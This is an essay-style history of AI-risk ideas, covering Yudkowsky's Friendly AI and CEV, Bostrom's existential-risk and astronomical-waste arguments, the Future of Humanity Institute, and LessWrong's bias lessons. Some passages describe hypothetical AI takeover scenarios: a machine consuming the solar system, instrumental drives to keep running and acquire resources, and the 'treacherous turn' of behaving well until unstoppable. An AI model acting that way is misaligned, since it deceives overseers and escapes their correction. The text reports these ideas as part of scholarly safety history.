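The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a document of nearly 300 pages that the institute released on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that are advanced enough to make plans in the real world and that benefit people without harming them. The term describes behaviour and doesn't require copying human feelings of friendship. He ruled out any method that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would stop working as the machine improved. He also thought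 it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force.

Yudkowsky considered a now-standard objection, in which an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the whole solar system into computing equipment and kills everyone in the process. He replied that the story is disturbing only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. People make such judgements with some complicated mental machinery, and if programmers could build an AI that fully understood it, they might not need to compromise on the design. But a machine could predict perfectly which actions people would call unfriendly and still take them, as a clever murderer does. Much of the rest of the document is about designing goals that would make the machine act on what it understood.

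His strategy hardly changed. The contents page marks "selective support" with a plus sign, and regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs. In 2008 he recalled that he had treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan and had still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He gave himself credit for at least dropping the open development project of 1999. A note he added to the plan by April 2001 confirms that he had dropped it, but explains the decision differently and doesn't mention safety. He had come to think that a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed.

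### The change of about 2002

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traces the decisive idea to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a mindless device that guaranteed a particular outcome by constraining the events that led up to it. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and the device gave him a third thing to compare. All three push the future into a small set of the possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without wanting anything, and a superintelligence might steer the world just as effectively towards whatever result its design specified.

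He then looked back at the machine he had designed in 1997, which was supposed to gather what it needed to discover the meaning of life. As far as he could tell, it would have killed everyone and turned all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

A reader called Roko objected in a comment on the essay that not every mind is an optimization process, and gave his own as an example. He added that a kind of machine isn't worth building just because it is easy to describe mathematically. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't consistently maximize anything. Given this objection, the insight is a reason to think that some superintelligences would be indifferent to people, but whether a particular one would be depends on its design.

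His plans changed only now. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write code, which he said lowered people's status in his field. Earlier he had argued that delay would let less careful projects win. He now thought that being the most careful project gave no protection if that project still got it wrong. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubted this approach in the comments. He thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would also finish after somebody else had built an AI. Another reader replied that building an AI first is pointless if it leads to a bad outcome.

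The date of this change is uncertain. In one essay Yudkowsky put it in "late 2002". In another, published days earlier, he said he wasn't sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who had been present had already corrected him once. A commenter thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. MIRI dates its own shift to around 2003. On his website, Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. A remark that appears to be his, quoted on LessWrong in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, sets the cutoff at "before like 2003 or so".

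Some of these people were probably dating different events. By June 2001, Yudkowsky had accepted that a superintelligence had to be designed to be safe, and the commenter's relief fits that change. At least a year later, he stopped wanting to rush to build one. MIRI's account combines both changes in one sentence.

The quoted remark also describes the earlier Yudkowsky as someone who "didn't find out about heuristics and biases yet". In 2008 he blamed his long mistake partly on this ignorance. He had asked whether he was allowed to believe ideas he liked, and whether he was forced to believe ideas he disliked. But by his own account, he found the error by worrying about a donor and then by writing fiction. If the dates are roughly right, the psychology of bias helped him explain his mistake afterwards but probably did little to change his mind about AI.

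### Coherent extrapolated volition

Once Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to discover what was right by itself, he had to say what its makers should tell it to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the machine work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and that it act only where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky called a person's deeper wish their volition. For example, someone who picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B, wants box B in an important sense.

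*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates how this might work with an imaginary country where the Dexters insist that everyone drive on the right and the Sinisters insist on the left. Both want fewer road deaths, and each believes its rule achieves this. They would agree if they knew the accident figures, so the machine can choose the safer side, even though half the country currently demands the other.

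If a third party considers the left side of the road sacred, and would still do so after learning every relevant fact, the machine no longer has a shared wish to carry out. This is the main difficulty with the proposal, because nobody knows how many human disagreements would be resolved by learning the facts and how many would persist. The result may also depend on how the machine extrapolates. People who read the accident figures before they meet the believers may end up with different convictions from people who meet the believers first. Somebody has to choose the procedure, and that choice depends on their own values.

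Yudkowsky thought debating what to ask for was premature, and compared it to planning the victory party before winning the revolution. Unless programmers knew how to make a machine reliably pursue a chosen goal, their intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome". In 1999 he had wanted to secure enough computing power for a seed AI as soon as possible. By 2004 he thought faster computers did nothing to make an AI friendly, and that each improvement reduced the skill needed to wipe out the human species.

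## How Nick Bostrom turned a transhumanist hope into the study of existential risk

In 1999, while Yudkowsky still trusted superintelligences to work out what was right, Nick Bostrom was urging people to give them good values. Over the next few years Bostrom came to treat this problem as part of a larger subject, the ways humanity could permanently lose its future. He spoke about them in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, and asked for comments on a longer version in a post headed *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He published the finished paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), while he was at Yale, in a journal that the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In it he complained that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on such risks.

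The people Bostrom thanked included Robin Hanson, the moral philosopher Peter Singer and Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for more on badly programmed superintelligence. This citation is much better evidence that Yudkowsky influenced him than the fact that they were on the same mailing list.

### The definition

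Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). He gave examples for five of the six resulting categories.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | You die in a car crash |
| Local | One country has a recession | Genocide |
| Global | The ozone layer thins | Existential risk |

Bostrom called an outcome "terminal" for a person if it killed them or, like a life sentence in prison, left them unable to live the life they hoped for. He applied the same idea to humanity, and defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war doesn't qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

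Bostrom also counts a risk as real even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible, because people have to decide using the probabilities they have at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still called the test the first existential risk that people had created.

He divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions refer to posthumans, by which he meant people whose abilities and lifespans technology has greatly increased.

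| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Somebody releases tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses after using up the coal and oil it would need to rebuild |
| Shriek | People become posthuman, but in a very narrow and undesirable way | One uploaded mind improves itself, takes over and lets nobody else upload |
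| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Minds that spend resources on play lose out to minds that spend everything on growth |

Bostrom listed eleven bangs roughly from most to least probable, and badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. His example, which Yudkowsky had also discussed, was a machine that uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. The example fits awkwardly among the bangs, which are disasters that wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, because the machine itself might count as such life. If it does, the disaster is the loss of everything else that could have existed.

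Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This was an example of what he called differential technological development, which means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The argument for getting superintelligence first depends on the assumption that people can't make it much safer by waiting, but by 2004 Yudkowsky thought they could.

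Bostrom put the overall probability of an existential disaster at 25 percent or more. He didn't calculate this figure or say by when the disaster would happen, so it is hard to see what could disprove it. He thought the exact number mattered little, since even a 1 percent chance would deserve serious attention.

He drew on the psychology of bias in judging these probabilities. He argued that people get much of their picture of the future from fiction, and that a film in which everyone dies without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch. They may therefore overrate dramatic scenarios, such as a war against robots, and underrate dull ones. He called this "good-story bias". He also cited a survey in which 94 percent of sociologists considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. But he admitted that the evidence on how people estimate risks was mixed, and that people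 who misjudge their own prospects might not misjudge those of a species.

### The posthuman clause

If ten billion people lived in peace and good health for the next million years with roughly today's technology, Bostrom would class this as a crunch, of the kind he called "technological arrest", because these people would never become posthuman. This future, which most people would call a success, belongs in the same box of his grid as a nuclear war that kills everybody.

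Bostrom openly drew the clause from transhumanism. In a footnote, he cited the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he had helped to write, for the meaning of "posthumanity". He also used the clause to defend technology. He reasoned that people who gave up advanced technology would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster, because failing to develop it would itself be one. That is true by definition, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that becoming posthuman is so important.

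Even more radically, Bostrom pointed out that if a desirable future has to include many of the people alive today, then a perfectly smooth transition that takes eighty years is also a disaster, because nearly all of them will have died. A person who accepts this would regard ordinary ageing as an emergency, somewhat as the Extropians did. Bostrom said that whether a desirable future has to include these people was a profound problem about value, and he left it open.

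Much of the concept still holds without the clause. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be terrible can still count the bangs as existential risks. They can also count a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, since both are bad for ordinary humans. But they can no longer claim that a contented humanity that stays as it is has suffered something comparable to extinction.

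Later definitions omit the word "posthuman". According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom's 2013 version refers to the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". *Existential risk*, an entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on a forum for AI-safety researchers, defines the term as a risk of "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity", such as extinction or permanent global totalitarianism. People who do not want to become posthuman can use either definition, but they still need some view of how good the future could be. The word "astronomically" goes back to a calculation Bostrom published a year after his first definition.

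### Lives lost per second

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The rule doesn't depend on how good the okay outcome is, so following it means choosing a 91 percent chance of a mediocre future over a 90 percent chance of a splendid one. To justify this rule, he had to show that survival matters far more than almost anything else.

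*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the suns that are now "illuminating and heating empty rooms". A civilisation that settled other stars could use their energy to support people. Bostrom estimated how many people could live this way in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

| | Low estimate: biological people | High estimate: minds on computers |
|---|---|---|
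| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What one star supports | 10¹⁰ people | 10⁴² operations a second, enough for 10²⁵ minds |
| Alive at the same time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | More than 10¹³ | About 10²⁹ |

The figure of 10²⁵ minds is a star's computing power divided by 10¹⁷, the upper estimate for a human brain in Bostrom's 1998 paper on superintelligence. The bottom row is the number alive divided by the roughly 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds in a century, assuming each life lasts that long. The results are about 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10²⁸, and Bostrom rounded the second up. Even on the low estimate, each second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth.

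Bostrom concluded from these numbers that avoiding disaster matters more than speed, although they seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible, as many Extropians wanted. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the time available, while a disaster that prevents settlement wastes all of it.

Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a 99 percent chance of getting there. The expected value is 0.99 × 1,000 million = 990 million years' worth. If people could make success certain by waiting 10 million years, they would get 1.00 × (1,000 − 10) million, which is also 990 million. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, and more if the galaxies last longer or the original chance of success was lower. Reducing it by one in a million would still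 be worth a delay of about a thousand years.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. He kept the Extropians' forecast of a populated universe and used it to argue for caution. By "astronomical waste", the phrase in his paper's title, he mainly meant the loss from settling space late. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out, people now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never settling it.

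### What the argument assumes

The calculation depends on the assumptions that space settlement is possible and that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called the second assumption weak, meaning easy to satisfy, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely give its members tolerable lives. But his own "whimper" scenario casts doubt on this, because competition in it rewards whatever spreads fastest, which may not even be conscious. A settled universe could be worth very little, or worse than nothing if its inhabitants suffered, so the chance of settling it isn't the same as the chance of a good future.

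He also assumed that well-being adds up, so that having twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who cares mainly that art, friendship and knowledge exist may think one flourishing planet provides most of what matters and a trillion more add little. Bostrom replied that the conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

Another premise is that a life counts equally whenever it takes place. Economists normally count later benefits for less. Bostrom thought the argument would still hold with some discounting, but it doesn't hold with much. If each year's value counts for 1 percent less than the previous year's, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. But at that rate, one death today also matters more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years, and it is hard to say why the date should make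 such a difference.

Many people will object to using expected value for such tiny probabilities. On the low estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain about 10³⁰ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one part in a quintillion (10¹⁸) would then be worth a trillion lives, more than everyone now on Earth. Nobody can tell whether a given action changes the risk by that much, or in which direction. This objection is strongest against people who rely on the size of the stakes alone, and much weaker against someone who thinks the risk is 25 percent and has a definite plan for lowering it.

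The most disputed premise is that creating happy people who would otherwise never exist is good. On a person-affecting view, we have duties to people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it cuts lives short. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it comparable to poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be one important cause among several.

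His reply depends on the transhumanist hope that some people now alive might survive to share in the settled universe, if a Singularity or a cure for ageing comes in time. He thought forecasts of technology too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below about 1 percent. If these people could go on gaining from billions of years of expanded life, even a 1 percent chance would be worth an enormous amount to them. But they would have to live until then, so a person who holds this view wants speed as well as safety, and may accept some extra risk of extinction to avoid dying of old age first. Bostrom has recently returned to this trade-off in work on when to build superintelligence.

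### Bias research in defence of enhancement

Bostrom continued to defend human enhancement while he wrote about extinction. He wrote *The Reversal Test* (2006) with Toby Ord, a philosopher who later helped found effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They suspected that much of the opposition to making people cleverer came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

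They cited a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred what they had, and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. Most people in both groups apparently preferred their own service because they already had it.

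Bostrom and Ord's test is to consider a change in the opposite direction. Suppose Clara thinks it would be bad for society if a safe genetic treatment made everyone slightly more intelligent. She also thinks it would be bad to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Clara then has to believe that the current level of human intelligence is better than any level close to it. Few possible levels can have this property, so she needs to explain why ours does. If she can't, she has reason to suspect bias.

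They considered several explanations Clara might offer. Evolution may have set a trait at the right level, as it probably did with the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and a larger brain needed more energy when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous because a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. Food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Clara might also say that change is expensive, which is a fair reason for Americans not to adopt the metric system.

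They had a second test for that reply. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become cleverer than people were before the accident. Clara would hardly want to add more poison to prevent this. But then she accepts the same result she opposed when a treatment would have produced it, and the disruption of change doesn't explain the difference.

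Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, criticised the whole approach as "economistic ethics". Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that opponents of enhancement can also accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of novelty. The test can expose a lazy objection, but a person who fails it may still be right. It also works best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord conceded in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large ones, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best level. Transhumanists mostly hoped for very large changes, so the test gives them less support than it may seem to.

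Bostrom and Ord's 2006 article combines transhumanist aims with research on bias, and it links them to existential risk by citing Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom and Ord argued that cleverer people might be better at protecting humanity from disaster. They were writing about human intelligence, so even in 2006 two people at the centre of this work could combine these ideas without making AI the subject. Rationality trainers later took an interest in the reversal test too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Reversal test* cites a 2012 checklist of rational habits by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning.

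### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, who had made a fortune in computing and written more than 100 books, gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, repeats a story that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which, and Martin died in 2013, so nobody is likely to confirm it. Only a small part of the money went to Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts Martin's support for the institute at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

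Anders Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, had known Bostrom through the Extropians. He came for an interview in July 2005 and started work in January 2006. For a time both men lodged with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. The institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its first years.

From 2006 to 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute ran its first big project, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. In May 2007 the staff held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and reproducing its workings in software. The Extropians had argued for years about this idea, which they called uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the workshop into a 2008 report on the technical advances emulation would require.

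The institute's choice of topics is imperfect evidence of what its staff cared about most. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to study less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". This could be hindsight, but he also quotes an older LessWrong comment in which the institute blamed a lack of unrestricted money for making its staff "chase academic funding pots".

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology, with two chapters by Yudkowsky. The institute held a conference on the same theme that year, where Yudkowsky also spoke. Global catastrophic risks include more than existential risks, because a disaster can kill a large part of humanity without ending its prospects. This broader scope made it easier to bring in specialists who had never thought about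 posthumans, since an asteroid expert could contribute without accepting the arguments in "Astronomical Waste".

### From one chapter to a book

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically about AI, where he circulated an early manuscript. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety. The enhancement project was ending by then, and Sandberg says the staff had come to think enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes.

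Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Much of its argument rests on two claims. The first is the orthogonality thesis, his old claim against Yudkowsky that intelligence doesn't determine goals. The second, which Steve Omohundro had already argued, is that machines with very different goals would share many subgoals, such as continuing to run and acquiring resources. Together, the two claims suggest that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile to people. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which he had used since about 2003, is a machine told to make paperclips that converts the Earth into paperclip factories. It closely resembles the machine that makes park benches in his 1998 comment on Vinge, but now he could explain how such a machine might come about.

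He also described the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while people can still stop it and changes course once they can't. If this can happen, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want a helpful owl and go looking for an egg before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Seth Baum, who also studies global catastrophes, told Ough that the book's picture of a single machine taking over now seems dated, because developers appear to be heading towards many different systems. He thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake, given how little useful AI existed when Bostrom was writing. Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, was more critical. She thought much of its research was poor, and that it treated AI, disease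 and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives produce all of them. Her second criticism applies equally to Bostrom's earlier list of bangs.

### Closure

The institute grew to about 40 people before the pandemic, but its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy got worse. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Sandberg blames bureaucracy and reports that getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to help run the institute, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

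In January 2023 Bostrom published a message he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for it, having learned that a critic was about to make it public. In the message he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Some of the institute's staff found the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, and according to Bostrom, the university told him that the affair had nothing to do with the decision.

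That year he also published *Deep Utopia*, about a world in which superintelligence has turned out well. Some readers thought it showed he had become more optimistic. He told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking" and that, when he wrote *Superintelligence*, describing the dangers had seemed more urgent than describing the benefits.

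## Overcoming Bias and LessWrong: how lessons in reasoning led readers to AI risk

On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky e-mailed eight mailing lists drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one on errors of judgement and the other on AI. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) advised anyone who planned to read both to start with the chapter on judgement. He called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to replace their links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the new chapter.

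He addressed the message to SL4 and copied it to the Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association, the Singularity Institute's volunteers, a list about general AI and three more groups. Judging by their names, none of these lists was for people interested mainly in psychology, so in mid-2006 he was bringing research on bias to people who already cared about the future. Within two years he was also publishing essays about AI on a blog where people came to read about reasoning.

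### The chapter on bias

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) observes that few people would choose to destroy the world, so if it happens "it will probably be by mistake". Most of the chapter describes experiments on errors in judgment. In one experiment on hindsight, people judged whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions, but 57 percent of those who also knew that a flood had happened called the city negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight made almost no difference.

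In another experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. After a later group heard a long explanation of the problem and saw their own scores, their misses fell from 34 percent to 19 percent, still far above 2 percent.

Yudkowsky also discussed people who ask why nobody is doing anything about a danger if it is real. In an earlier experiment, psychologists let smoke into a room, and 75 percent of people sitting alone reported it. When two other people in the room deliberately ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did. Someone who judges the risk of extinction by whether others seem worried may be making the same mistake.

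Yudkowsky also used himself as an example. People who hear that a technology is beneficial tend to conclude that it is also safe, even if they have learned nothing about its safety. He had once expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and had felt "not the least anxiety" about it. He had also put a 90 percent chance on somebody developing AI between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he now called "complete gibberish". He had come across the research on overconfidence by accident in a casual online description, and had been so incredulous that he wrote to its author. He thought somebody should have warned him, and he wanted a curriculum for people who study existential risk.

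The chapter also warns readers who enjoy finding biases in other people. In a study of students' views on gun control and affirmative action, those who knew most about politics were more prone to bias, because they had more facts to use against arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky added that psychology can't settle a factual question. When one writer seemed to consider a slow rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a very fast one, Yudkowsky replied that no amount of psychologizing can tell you "the exact slope of that curve". The same advice applied to his own readers whenever they used a lesson about bias to reach a conclusion about machines.

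### The chapter on AI

Yudkowsky (2006) began the second chapter by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Nobody has accident statistics for superintelligence, and many biases get worse when information is scarce, so he again urged people to start with the first chapter. That chapter is meant to make readers distrust their quick reactions to AI, which the second chapter goes through.

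One quick reaction is to underestimate intelligence. The word makes people think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, which Yudkowsky thought was tiny compared with the gap between humans and other animals. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that intelligent animals invented guns. Another reaction is to assume that a machine will turn out friendly. Yudkowsky said an attempt to build a friendly AI could fail technically, if the program didn't work as its makers thought it did, or philosophically, if it worked as intended but they had been trying to build the wrong thing.

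Yudkowsky's chapters on cognitive bias and AI rest on very different evidence. He called cognitive bias "settled science" for which he only had to quote the literature, but said he had found no major works to cite on AI and had to argue from his own analysis. Someone who reads about dozens of experiments and then reads an argument in the same confident voice may trust the argument more than its evidence justifies.

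Readers of the finished book probably didn't follow Yudkowsky's advice about the order in which to read his two chapters. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* starts on page 91 and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) starts on page 308, with at least nine chapters by other authors in between. A blog gave him much more control over what people read first.

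### Two blogs

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong. Yudkowsky (2008) says on his website that he posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster. He also says the blog had about 250,000 page views a month. The number of readers is hard to estimate from this figure, which could reflect about 8,000 people opening one page a day or 250,000 people opening a single page each.

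The essays depend heavily on one another, and Yudkowsky recommended reading them in order. He grouped them by theme into what became known as the Sequences. A reader could begin with an essay about bank tellers and, a few months later, reach one about superintelligence that relied on all the essays in between. The audience was only partly new, since the commenters included Hal Finney and Mitchell Porter, who had argued about the Singularity on the Extropians' list in 1998.

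In early 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where any member could post, and moved his old essays there to give people something to read. The EA Forum dates the opening to early March, but GreaterWrong, another site for browsing LessWrong posts, lists "About Less Wrong" under 23 February. The exact date is unclear from the archive because it also contains essays that first appeared on the older blog.

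LessWrong opened with a ban on discussing the Singularity and human-level AI, which lasted until the end of April 2009, according to the site's *Topic that must not be named*. Yudkowsky thought Overcoming Bias had recently spent too much time on these subjects. He and Hanson had debated the speed of an intelligence explosion there in 2008, in posts later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). LessWrong members joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", so many of them clearly knew which institute it was. But for about two months, newcomers could learn Yudkowsky's lessons in reasoning without hearing much about what he had concluded from them.

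### Detailed stories about the future

People who have learned from the Linda problem that an extra detail can't make a claim more probable can use that lesson to criticise forecasts. In an example from Yudkowsky's chapter, business students about to fly to Bangkok would pay an average of $7.44 for terrorism insurance on the entire trip. They would pay $13.90 to cover just the two flights and $17.19 to cover only the flight home, because the narrower danger was easier to picture.

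He was especially suspicious of detailed reassurance. Suppose a superintelligence will be safe only if five independent things all go right, each with a 90 percent chance. The chance that all five go right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which is lower than most people would guess. By contrast, he thought any one of many disasters could cause human extinction. Seven independent dangers with a 10 percent chance each give a 52 percent chance of at least one.

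The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support either side without a premise about machines. If each of the five safeguards would be enough by itself, the chance that they all fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The fear of an intelligence explosion also depends on several claims all being true. Giving each of the four premises of Good's argument an 80 percent chance makes the chance of an explosion 41 percent, without considering whether it would do harm. So people have to find out whether the safeguards back each other up or all have to work, and they can't learn that from research on bias.

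### The size of the stakes

Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In a study of drinking water, people offered only four times as much to remove a risk of death that was 600 times as large. Yudkowsky concluded that raising the number of possible deaths from 10 million to 100 million hardly makes people more determined to prevent them, because the change only "adds one more zero on paper".

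The bird study may be a weaker example than it seems. He mentioned that people may have a sum in mind for the environment in general and offer it whatever the question, in which case they weren't putting a value on the birds. The drinking water study is harder to dismiss this way, because the offers did rise with the risk, though much too slowly.

Readers took the lesson further in the comments on *Something to Protect*, an essay that Yudkowsky (2008) posted on Overcoming Bias that January. They were debating whether to save 400 people for certain or take a 90 percent chance of saving 500. The gamble saves 450 people on average, so it has the higher expected value. A reader who signed as "Unknown" then changed the choice to saving 4 people for certain or taking a 0.00000009 percent chance of saving 5 billion. This gamble still saves more people on average, 4.5, but it will almost certainly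 save nobody. Unknown used to prefer the certain option in a case like this, but wrote that "Eliezer has converted me".

A reader called Zubon answered that Yudkowsky had already made such a choice. He could have become a firefighter and almost certainly prevented several deaths within a year, but he worked instead to prevent an unfriendly AI, which was very unlikely to be created in that time. The discussion had started with a puzzle about 400 lives and reached Yudkowsky's career in AI safety within a few comments. Another reader, Z. M. Davis, joked that the lords of a simulated universe were using a threat to demand $100 for the Singularity Institute. If a tiny chance of affecting enormous stakes always outweighs a near-certain smaller benefit, it is hard to explain why nobody should pay.

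Scope neglect is a good reason to distrust the feeling that extinction is only a little worse than a large war, whatever one believes about AI. The case for giving money to AI research also assumes that machines might cause extinction and that the money would change the odds. With about six billion people alive in 2006, a project that lowered the risk by one in ten million would save 600 of them on average, while one that lowered it by one in a billion would save six. A person who avoids scope neglect may still not know which of these describes the Singularity Institute.

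### Minds unlike ours

Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people insisted that God can be in many places at once, and then heard stories in which God did things like save people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Others heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and they made the same mistake, though less strongly. So people who say that an AI would be nothing like a person may still imagine it as one.

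He thought evolution explained this. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human being, so they could predict it by imagining themselves in its place. But humans occupy only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and he thought two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. People who expect a machine to resent its makers, or to become kinder as it grows wiser, are assuming it has human motives. Yudkowsky himself had believed something close to the second idea in 1996.

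Yudkowsky used the name "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of predicting what an AI will do from its abilities while ignoring its motives. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. That doesn't follow, because the superintelligence would also have to want to bake them. Yudkowsky applied this to both hopes and fears. "AI could cure diseases, so we should build it" leaves out what the AI would want, and so does "AI could wipe us out, so we shouldn't". He rejected the second argument too, although it was the simplest one for his own side.

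This lesson is a good argument against confident predictions of what "AIs" in general will want. It doesn't show that a particular machine would be dangerous, because engineers don't pick at random from all possible minds. They choose a design, test it and discard versions that misbehave, and they now train many systems on human writing. The resulting systems might have values close to human ones or far from them. Yudkowsky answered in 2006 that engineers might put together algorithms without understanding why they worked, and then be wrong about what they had built. The wide variety of possible minds supports this claim about engineering only indirectly.

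### Safety plans and the wish to stop looking

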